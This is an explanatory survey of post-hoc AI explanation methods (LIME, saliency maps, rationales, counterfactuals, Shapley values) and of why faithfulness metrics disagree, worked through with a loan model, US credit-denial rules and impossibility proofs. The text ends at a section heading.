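# Explanations of AI decisions: why no agreed measure shows they give the model's real reasons, and the case for judging them by their use

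## What a post-hoc explanation is and what it would mean for it to be right

A black box, in machine learning, is a model whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose computation they cannot follow. It might take a loan application and return a risk score, or take a photograph and return a label. A company can create a black box by keeping its model secret, but a model can also be a black box simply because it is too large to follow. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes a small neural network trained to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student. Even this network has 941 weights, the adjustable numbers that govern its behaviour, and publishing them all would not give a student a reason for her predicted grade.

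Researchers in explainable AI have responded with post-hoc explanations, which account for an output after the model has produced it. These explanations come either from a separate method that probes the model or from text the model itself generates.

People want such accounts for different purposes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted them to help people decide whether to act on a prediction and whether to use a model at all. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. Its 94% accuracy on posts held back from training hid a fault that their explanations revealed: it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them from the atheism group.

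Other users need explanations for other purposes. A clinician may want to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. A US lender that turns down an applicant must by law state the principal reasons, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. (How far EU law grants a similar right is a long-running dispute.) Wachter and colleagues list three aims for the person affected by a decision: to understand it, to contest it, and to learn what would have to change for a better result. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, contrast a loan applicant with a scientist studying protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list with no false entries because she will act on it, while the scientist would rather weed out false entries than miss something.

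Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." For example, a scorecard that adds ten points for a steady job and subtracts twenty for a missed payment needs no separate explanation. A black box does need one, and because that explanation is separate from the model, it can differ from how the model works.

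### The main forms

The method of Ribeiro and colleagues, called LIME, builds a local surrogate: a simple stand-in that only has to imitate the black box near one input. For a piece of text, LIME deletes words at random to make several thousand altered copies and runs the black box on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The fitted weights, one per word, are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

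ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where f is the black box, x the input, and g a candidate from a family G of simple models. The term πₓ is the weight that each altered copy gets for its closeness to x. L adds up the weighted squared differences between f and g, so it grows as the imitation gets worse. Ω(g) penalises complexity, in the case of text by capping the number of words. The linear model that comes out is perfectly readable, but it is not the model that made the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that where f is highly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear g to find.

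Saliency maps do something similar for images. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began from a linear classifier, in which the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network has no such fixed weights, so they approximated its score for a class by a linear function around the image in question:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b

Here w is the derivative of the score with respect to the pixels, evaluated at that image. The map shows the magnitude of w at each pixel, and computing it takes a single backward pass through the network. Unlike a linear model's weights, which apply to every image, w applies only to that image and, strictly, only to tiny changes to it.

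A rationale names a set of important features without giving them scores. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) used beer reviews, where the rationale for a five-star appearance rating would be the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". They required a rationale to be short and to produce nearly the same prediction on its own. Their system trains the part that selects the words together with the part that predicts from them, so it is not strictly post hoc. A common post-hoc approach is to score the features and keep the few that score highest. Either way, the reader learns which words mattered but not what the model did with them, which a readable model would show.

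Counterfactual explanations name a change that would have altered the result. In the example of Wachter and colleagues, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a statement, they freeze the model's weights and search for an altered input x′ by solving

min over x′, max over λ of [ λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

The first term pushes the model's output towards the desired result y′, and the second keeps x′ close to the real input x. Their preferred distance d divides the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies. Minimising it tends to leave most features unchanged.

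They printed results for five people from the law-school data. For the two Black students among them, the smallest change that produced an average predicted grade included changing their race, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of what the decision depends on. It gives one point where the model's answer changes, rather than the whole rule that a readable model would show.

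A language model can also explain its own answers when asked. In *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues write that these self-explanations attract interest partly because methods like LIME need a lot of computation on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They call self-explanations highly plausible but "questionably faithful". One reason for doubt is that the model produces the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. Another is that asking for reasons can change the answer. But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a language model's behaviour better when they had its self-explanations, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, so the explanations carry some real information. Still, a self-explanation is more output from the model, and reading it does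 not show the computation as reading a simple model does.

### Shapley values and a loan model

The remaining form, Shapley-value attribution, comes from game theory, where it divides a joint cost among the players who caused it. Applied to a model, it treats the input features as the players. A loan model from Shanklin and colleagues illustrates the arithmetic.

The model's score is the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. Adding 1 to the score multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7. The lender compares a rejected applicant with a reference applicant it would approve and finds four differences. The rejected applicant has a short credit history, high utilization (she uses much of her available credit), a delinquency (a late or missed payment) and several recent inquiries from other lenders. The short history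 and high utilization together add 4 to the score, but either alone adds nothing. The delinquency adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other differences. Her score is therefore 9.5 above the reference applicant's.

To compute the Shapley values, we start from the reference and switch the four factors to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each switch. We do this for all 24 possible orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) and average each factor's changes.

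| Factor | Movement of the score when it switches | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 in 12 orders, 0 in 12 | 2 |
| High utilization | 4 in 12 orders, 0 in 12 | 2 |
| Delinquency | 3 in all 24 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 in all 24 | 2.5 |

Short history moves the score only if utilization has already switched, which happens in half of the 24 orders, so its average effect is (12 × 4 + 12 × 0) / 24 = 2. Utilization also averages 2, because it moves the score only if short history has already switched. The four values add up to 9.5, as they must.

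The general formula does this bookkeeping without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i. In this example, v(S) is the model's score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For short history, only sets containing utilization contribute to the sum. Utilization alone has weight 2/24, utilization with either one of the other two features has 2/24 each, and utilization with both has 6/24. These weights add up to 12/24, so the value for short history is half of 4, which is 2.

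Lundberg and Lee based their widely used method, SHAP, on Shapley values. They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The effects must add up to the model's output, and a missing feature must have zero effect. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its effect must not fall.

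The proof leaves open what it means for a feature to be absent. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists three common choices: put in a reference value, as in the loan example, average over the values the feature takes in the data, or average only over values that fit with the features already known. SHAP by definition uses the third, though in practice it often approximates that average. The choice can change which features get credit. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten input variables. Those seven got zero with a reference value, but non-zero values with the third choice, computed from the training data.

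Even in the loan example, where the rule is fully known, the 2 for short history is correct only as an average. Switching that factor on or off changes the score by either 4 or 0. A different model that simply added 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 would receive the same four values, so someone who has only the attributions cannot recover the interaction that is visible in the loan model itself.

### Convincing and correct

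In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated two qualities of an explanation that earlier papers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. A program that learns to write justifications by copying human ones will probably sound convincing, but nothing guarantees that its text has any connection to the model it is supposed to explain.

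They worried about cases such as a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, since the judge has little reason to doubt it. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), the same two researchers went further. They described plausibility as an incentive of whoever does the explaining, not a property of the explanation, and concluded that pursuing it is an ethical issue.

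More recent work adds a third quality, which Sun (2026) calls utility in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. An explanation has utility if it helps its user achieve a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. A useful explanation need not be faithful, as a hypothetical case from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In their example, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so they perform better, even though the highlights have no connection to what the model relied on. The case is contrived, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' results.

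They also held that when designers call a model inherently interpretable, that claim has to be checked. For example, researchers had treated attention weights, which a language model uses to combine information from different words, as a direct view of the model's reasoning, but later studies cast doubt on that.

### The missing ground truth

Researchers can measure a model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with known answers. To measure an explanation's faithfulness the same way, they would need a ground truth, an independently known account of the model's real reasons. The loan model has one because its rule is written down, but a black box does not, and if it did, nobody would need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg made the same point about human judges of faithfulness: "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary".

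Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, ran four explanation methods on a neural network's prediction that a person had diabetes. SHAP counted the person's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while integrated gradients, a method related to saliency maps, counted it as evidence for. The prediction itself doesn't show which explanation is right, and Rawal and colleagues note that in real settings there is no known correct explanation to compare them with. They also report that of roughly 300 papers proposing new explanation methods, one in three supported its method only with anecdotes.

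Human judgement is a poor substitute for the missing answer key. Lei and colleagues found that 96% of the words their system selected for a beer's appearance lay in sentences that people had marked as being about appearance. This result measures plausibility, or agreement with human readers. When a model has gone wrong, a plausible explanation can differ from one that gives the model's real reasons. People asked to mark the words that identify a post about atheism would not mark "Posting", so the explanation that exposed the faulty newsgroup classifier would score badly, while one that hid the fault behind religious vocabulary would score well.

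The main alternative is to test the explanation against the model's behaviour, for instance by deleting the features it names to see whether the output changes. Many such metrics exist, and their results do not always agree. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubted that a pass-or-fail test of faithfulness makes sense, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must deviate from it on some inputs. They asked for faithfulness to be measured by degree, so that people could judge when a method is faithful enough for practical use.

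The first question is whether anyone can measure the correctness of a post-hoc explanation without already knowing the model's reasons. If not, the second is whether usefulness can replace correctness. Wachter and colleagues leaned toward usefulness in 2017, when they proposed fitting explanations to what a person needs in order to act. Herrewijnen and colleagues also want researchers to judge explanations by the decisions and actions they support, but as a complement to faithfulness, arguing that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". If they are right, usefulness can't replace correctness, and researchers still need a way to measure correctness.

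## Conceptual analysis: why "faithful to the model" does not settle on one measure

To measure correctness, researchers have to turn a phrase like "accurately reflects what the model did" into a formula. They have done this in several ways, and the formulas can rank the same explanations of the same decision in opposite orders, as the loan model illustrates.

### Three formulas and one rejected applicant

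Two well-known formulas come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers that give rationales. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output it gave, and let R be the set of features that the rationale names. Then

Comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(R alone)

An explanation does well when removing the features it names makes the model less confident in its answer (high comprehensiveness) and keeping only those features leaves the score nearly unchanged (low sufficiency). To apply the formulas to attributions, DeYoung and colleagues turned each attribution into a rationale by keeping its highest-scoring words, as many as human annotators had marked on average in the same dataset. They offered both formulas as a starting point and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

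A third formula scores the attributions directly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined

Infidelity(φ) = average over I of [ φᵀI − (s(x) − s(x − I)) ]²

Here I is a random change to the input and φ is the list of attributions. The product φᵀI is the sum of each feature's attribution times the change in that feature, which is the fall in the score that the attributions predict. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the predicted fall and the actual fall, so lower is better.

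In the loan model, removing a factor means resetting it to the reference applicant's value. Suppose the lender may name only two of the four factors. Three of the six possible pairs score as follows.

| Factors named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, recent inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| High utilization, delinquency | 7 | 6.5 |
| Short history, high utilization | 4 | 5.5 |

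Resetting delinquency and inquiries takes 3 and 2.5 off the log-odds. Keeping only those two loses the 4 that short history and high utilization add together. Resetting utilization and delinquency takes off 7, because the joint effect of 4 disappears along with the 3 for delinquency. But keeping only utilization and delinquency leaves just 3 of the original 9.5, since utilization adds nothing without a short history. Utilization and delinquency therefore make the better rationale by comprehensiveness, and delinquency and inquiries make the better one by sufficiency. (DeYoung and colleagues used probabilities instead of log-odds, but the order would be the same, because one rises whenever the other does.)

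The two formulas conflict because of the interaction. If each factor only added its own points, comprehensiveness would equal the total for the named factors and sufficiency would equal 9.5 minus that total, so the same pair would be best by both formulas.

Infidelity gives yet another result, which depends on the random change used. If the change resets one of the four factors, each with equal probability, attributions of 4 for short history, 4 for utilization, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries predict the effect of every reset exactly, so their infidelity is 0. Yet their two highest-scoring factors, short history and utilization, have the lowest comprehensiveness of all six pairs. The Shapley values (2, 2, 3 and 2.5) are off by 2 on two of the four resets and have an infidelity of 2. If the change instead resets all four factors at once, the Shapley values add up to the correct total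 of 9.5 and their infidelity drops to 0. The other attributions add up to 13.5, which is off by 4, and their infidelity rises to 16.

Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that the attributions with the least infidelity depend on how the tester changes the input. If the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time, the best attributions are the gradient, which is what a simple saliency map shows. If each change sets one whole feature to zero, they are those given by a method called occlusion, and if the changes remove random groups of features with suitable weights, they are the Shapley values. Each of these methods is the best by some version of infidelity, so a low figure means little until one knows which changes the tester chose. Yeh and colleagues gave reasons for some choices. They argued, for instance, that deleting scattered pixels from an image removes hardly any information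 because the neighbouring pixels remain, so they deleted square patches instead.

### The choices inside a metric

Shanklin and colleagues describe metrics of this type by three choices the designer must make: which altered inputs to compare with the original (the comparisons), what change in the model's score counts in the explanation's favour (the assessment rule), and how to combine the results into one number (the aggregation rule). For infidelity, the comparisons are the random changes, the assessment rule penalises the squared gap between predicted and actual change, and the aggregation rule is the average.

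They rewrote eight published metrics in this form and showed that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. They sorted the metrics into three families.

| Family | Metric | Altered input | What counts in favour | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Random changes | Attributions predict the change in score | Average |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random feature groups of one size, reset to a baseline | Larger attribution totals go with larger falls | Correlation |
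| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | Score falls | Single comparison |
| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked image regions scrambled, in growing sets | Score falls | Average |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | Noise added to top-ranked features | Score moves either way | Average |
| Retained support | Sufficiency | Only named features kept | Score stays high | Single comparison |
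| Retained support | Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image | Score is high | Average |
| Retained support | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise added to all other features | Score stays put | Average |

The correspondence metrics treat attributions as predictions about the score, but they can still disagree. For example, doubling every attribution leaves a correlation unchanged but would raise an infidelity of 0 above 0.

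To test for dependence, a researcher disturbs the features that the explanation ranks highest and checks that the model's score changes. Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve assess that change by the same rule. They differ only in that the first removes a single set of features and the second removes larger and larger sets. The prediction gap on important features uses a different rule, under which any large change in the score counts in the explanation's favour. Under comprehensiveness, it counts against the explanation if removing a feature makes the model more confident.

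Tests of retained support keep the important features and remove or disturb the rest. Sufficiency is one of these tests, while comprehensiveness is a test of dependence. The two conflict in the loan model because they test different things that a list of factors might mean, either that the decision depends on those factors or that those factors are enough to support it.

### Why the metrics disagree

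Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of such disagreement. First, people might hold rival concepts of faithfulness, as they do of fairness and privacy. For example, one camp might require an explanation to match the model's internal computation, while another requires only that the score fall when someone removes the named features. Second, everyone might share one concept that is too general to compute, with researchers filling in the details differently. Third, researchers might agree on the exact quantity and differ only in how accurately they estimate it, in which case better instruments would make their results converge.

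They argue that researchers share a concept but have filled in its details differently. Measurement error cannot be the main source of the disagreement, because the formulas define different quantities. In the loan example, every number is exact, and the ranking of the two rationales still reverses. To argue against rival concepts, they point out that all eight metrics rely on the same kind of evidence, the model's scores on the original and altered inputs.

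They also have an argument that doesn't depend on the table. Faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate, but a rationale or a list of attributions isn't a definite claim. "High utilization, delinquency" could mean that the score depended on these two factors, which is largely right, since resetting them removes 7 of the 9.5 points. It could also mean that they were enough to produce the score, which is wrong, since on their own they produce 3 points. The word "faithful" doesn't determine which the lender meant.

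The argument against measurement error is strong, but the argument against rival concepts is weaker because the framework admits only metrics that use the model through its scores. None of the eight metrics reflects the view that faithfulness is about the internal computation, so they share a standard of evidence partly because of how Shanklin and colleagues selected them. The framework also leaves out tests that change the model, such as removing features from the training data and retraining. It covers attributions and rationales for single predictions, and Shanklin and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to counterfactual explanations or to language models' self-explanations. They also allow that some choices, such as the reference value, may be a matter of specification in one setting and of measurement in another.

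If they are right, looking for one correct metric is a mistake, and it is better to ask which metric suits a given use. They tried to answer that question for one use that US law regulates closely.

### Credit-denial notices in the United States

The 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require US lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the act, says these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not omit a factor that was a principal reason, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The interpretation does not prescribe a single method for choosing the reasons. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew guidance that applied the duty in full to complex algorithms, but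 the statute and the official interpretation remain in force.

Legislators expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves in these notices. They also wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short, so that they could improve their record or correct mistakes in it. A false but innocuous reason would defeat both purposes.

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing such notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related features into factors that an applicant can understand, computes each factor's Shapley value relative to an approved reference applicant, and names the factors with the highest values. Shanklin and colleagues showed that the procedure selects the notice that has the highest value on a faithfulness metric. This metric resets random groups of factors, with particular weights, and measures how closely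 the fall in the score correlates with the share of the named factors in each group.

They then asked whether the legal setting justifies the metric's comparisons, starting with the reference applicant. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every predictor, though the procedure allows other choices. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line. The notice has to explain why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, so the natural contrast is the standard for approval. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. And an applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know how she differs from someone who just qualified, not from someone with an excellent record.

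The setting does not determine how to divide joint effects. In the loan model, delinquency and inquiries have the two highest Shapley values, so a notice with two reasons names them. But correcting either the short history or the high utilization would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the credit bureau had misreported the applicant's utilization, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

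Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not solve the problem. Suppose the penalty of 4 applied when *either* short history or high utilization was present. Correcting only one of them would then change nothing, so the ranking would give both factors zero, although correcting both would remove the penalty. The Shapley values would again be 2 and 2. Someone who saw only those values could not tell whether an applicant needed to fix one factor or both.

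Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking has to justify it, and that nothing in the regulation does so. They examined only the comparisons, and left the assessment and aggregation rules for later work. The result is modest even though they had a statute, an official commentary and a known legislative purpose to draw on. Most other uses of explanations come with much less guidance.

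### What readers take an explanation to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg had already looked for the missing claim in how readers understand the explanation. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, they called the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete". Their evidence came from two-step text models like the one Lei and colleagues built for beer reviews. In these models, a selector picks words from the text, and a predictor receives only those words. Researchers usually count the selected words as a faithful explanation by construction, since the predictor has no other input.

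But the selector can decide on the answer itself and pass it on through which words it selects, for example by picking words near the beginning of a text for one answer and near the end for another. To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict the model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On a sentiment task with two possible answers, it was correct 60% and 63% of the time for two designs, against 50% for chance. On a news task with four answers, it was correct 41% and 42% of the time, against 25% for chance. They noted that this does not prove that the predictors used the positions, only that the usual definition does not rule it out.

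A selector can also mislead with ordinary words. In one of their hypothetical examples, a reviewer likes a film about the history of Iran but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector predicts "negative" because of the word "Iran", then passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor sees only "disappointed", but a reader would be wrong to conclude that this word drove the decision.

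Jacovi and Goldberg traced these failures to a mismatch between what the model does and the story people read into its explanation. A reader may take highlighted words as a summary the model made before deciding, or as evidence it collected for a decision it had already made. They consider an explanation adequate only if the model's actual sequence of steps fits the reader's story. They therefore proposed a different sequence, in which the model first decides on the full text, a selector then picks supporting words, and a final check confirms that those words alone lead to the same answer. The check is a yes-or-no version of sufficiency. It supports the claim that the words are evidence for the decision, but not that they are everything behind it.

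Shanklin and colleagues agree that evaluation depends on what people take an explanation to claim, but they want reasons for attributing one claim instead of another. For example, an applicant whose credit notice lists "delinquency, recent inquiries" may well assume that fixing these would help her most, although Regulation B does not guarantee this. On Jacovi and Goldberg's view, the lender should then change the notice or the model until her assumption is true. To do that, the lender must know what applicants assume, which may differ from one applicant to another. Jacovi and Goldberg outlined the possible readings themselves, so researchers still need to find out which ones users of a particular system have.

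### Defining the problem before the method

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that researchers have worked in the wrong order, inventing an algorithm, calling its output an explanation, and then looking for uses. According to the paper, LIME's algorithm, for example, itself defines importance, so there is no independent definition to check its output against.

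Their main evidence concerns suppressor variables, which are features that improve a prediction without carrying any information about the answer themselves. Suppose that a measurement X₁ equals the quantity of interest Y minus an unrelated disturbance X₂. The best model adds the two back together:

X₁ + X₂ = Y

If Y is 1 and X₂ is 5, then X₁ is −4 and the model correctly returns 1. Knowing X₂ alone would not help anyone guess Y, but setting X₂ to 0 makes the model return −4. A metric based on removing features will therefore show X₂ to be important, and an explanation that gives it a high attribution will look faithful. In a more realistic case, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading, and an explanation may then list age among the model's reasons.

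Haufe and colleagues report proofs that LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and common versions of Shapley values can all give importance to suppressors. They propose a minimum condition, the statistical association property, which requires a method to mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the answer. They argue that if a method doesn't meet this condition, a doctor cannot check a model by comparing its reasons with medical knowledge, and a scientist cannot use the reasons to find the causes of a disease. The problem also affects models simple enough for people to read in full, such as the sum X₁ + X₂.

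An attribution to X₂ is correct as a statement about the model, because the model does add X₂ and deleting that input would ruin the predictions, but it is wrong as a statement about what predicts Y. Haufe and colleagues accept that different people need different answers. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, a regulator needs to know whether the model exploits that information or uses it to cancel a bias in another input, and the weight alone does not show which. They expect that defining the problems properly will produce several notions of correctness, one for each kind of use. Their proposal therefore reaches much the same conclusion as that of Shanklin and colleagues.

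Haufe and colleagues recommend starting by asking users what they need to know. Researchers would then write this down as a formal problem, design a method for it, analyse the method mathematically, and test it on artificial data with known answers. Only then would they work on other qualities such as robustness. The formal problem is the weak point because, as Haufe and colleagues concede, nobody can readily prove that it captures what the users meant. They therefore want researchers and users to write it together.

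Few researchers currently start with a definition. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, while 11% formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve. The figures are approximate, since the model agreed with a human check on 88% of 25 sampled answers, but the gap is wide. Subhash and colleagues also found that authors used "robustness", "stability" and even "fidelity" for the same property, and used the same word for different formulas.

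Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that practice alone gives researchers little reason to converge on a definition of explanation, because the field has no clear signal of progress. Engineers built successful neural networks long before anyone had a theory of them, but they could see that their networks predicted better and better on shared tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider faithfulness necessary in most cases but not enough, because an explanation can be correct and still too coarse to be useful.

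### True to the model and true of the world

The suppressor example involves two targets, the model and the world it makes predictions about. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) connected these targets to how an absent feature is filled in when computing Shapley values. The interventional method averages over all of the feature's values in the data, while the observational method averages only over those that fit with the known features.

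The observational method can give credit to a feature that the model does not use, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes example. That is a mistake if the goal is to explain what the model computes, but Chen and colleagues point out that it could help an auditor who suspects that a model uses a stand-in for a forbidden feature.

Chen and colleagues then compared the methods in two applications. For a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's features to the average, in the order given by the Shapley values, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional order. This test is close to circular, since in a linear model the interventional value is the effect of resetting a feature to its average. In the second application, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational method recovered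 more of those 40 genes from a model that had kept only a few genes from each correlated group. They concluded that neither method is right in general. The dispute continues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one group that recommends the interventional method for almost every purpose and another that opposes it in risk management because it runs the model on combinations of features that never occur.

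In the gene experiment, the researchers could count the true genes because they had chosen them. A biologist studying real patients has only the model and the explanation. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that these are never enough to establish how something in the world works, however good they are. Scientists test a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison shows whether the model reaches its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes.

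They support this with three cases. In an experiment by DeGrave and colleagues, neural networks learned to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and saliency maps showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. Swapping the markers between images confirmed that the maps were faithful. But the markers predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals.

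Testing at new hospitals exposed that fault. But suppose the misleading feature is the way patients lie for the X-ray, and that it accompanies the disease in every population available for testing. A model that relies on posture and a model that relies on the lungs would make identical predictions on all that data, so more testing of this kind could not distinguish them. Someone would have to alter an image deliberately or find a ward that positions every patient the same way, and either would require some prior knowledge of the disease and the clinic.

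In the last case, the model is right about every possible input and relies on nothing misleading. Oh and Jin argue that a second model could still give the same outputs through different internal steps. Faithful explanations of the two models would describe different structures, and at most one would match the world. A scientist who had the matching model would believe something true, but only by luck, since her evidence would have looked equally good with the other model.

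Oh and Jin grant that if known causes are built into a model, so that it has to work as the world does, a faithful explanation of the model can describe the world, but the knowledge then came from the model's designers and not from the explanation. They still accept explanations as a source of scientific hypotheses, provided that theory or experiments give independent reason to take them seriously. This affects the rejected loan applicant if she takes the reasons on her notice as advice on how to become less likely to default, but not if she is only asking about the lender's model.

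The pair of perfect models is also a problem for people who care only about the model. All eight metrics that Shanklin and colleagues analysed depend only on the model's scores. If two models give the same score for every input, these metrics will rate any attribution or rationale the same for both, even if it matches the internal steps of one and misdescribes those of the other.

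## Mathematical proofs: what explanations can tell and what an outsider can check

Two models can receive the same explanation but behave differently in ways that matter to someone acting on that explanation. Since 2022, several groups have proved when this can happen and how much data an outsider would need to detect it.

### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for many popular methods, a loan applicant cannot conclude from a positive attribution for her income that a higher income would raise her score.

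Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference inputs:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average of f over the reference inputs

When a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so do integrated gradients, which average the model's gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input.

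The user wants to know what happens to the output when one feature moves by up to δ from its actual value. She has two candidate answers, say "it rises" and "it falls", and some rule for choosing between them from the attributions. The rule's specificity is the probability that it answers "rises" when that is correct, and its sensitivity is the probability that it answers "falls" when that is correct. Both are worst cases over all the models in question. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that every such rule satisfies

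specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "falls" scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so no rule beats guessing. The theorem requires some reference inputs outside the range the user asks about, and a class of models flexible enough to match either candidate inside that range and a simple piecewise-linear function outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

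An example with one feature shows why. The input is 5, the reference inputs are 0 and 10, and straight lines join the points in this table.

| Feature value | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Output of model B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both models return 1 at the input and average 0 over the references, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both, even though A rises around 5 and B falls. If we change both models to return 1 at the two reference points, the attribution drops to 0, although neither model has changed between 4 and 6. An attribution of zero therefore doesn't show that a feature has no effect. One group of medical researchers had taken Shapley values near zero to show exactly that when deciding which eligibility criteria a cancer trial could drop.

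This is a worst-case result, and trained models might behave better. For the very simple models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that under mild conditions the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, where SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on images. The gradient is provably reliable for small enough changes. Switching to another method that satisfies the usual axioms is less promising, because *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that those axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

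Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs it concerns. To find out whether a feature matters near x, for example, one can change it at random n times within the range δ and see whether the output moves. If the output never changes faster than L times the feature, this test raises no false alarms and detects an effect of size ε with probability

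1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five evaluations give 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that might act together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a watermark of ten pixels needs roughly 20,000 to reach 90%. The improvement comes from evaluating the model at the inputs the question is about. Knowing L does not exempt SHAP from the impossibility theorem, which also holds for models that obey such a limit.

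### Each method fits its own neighbourhood

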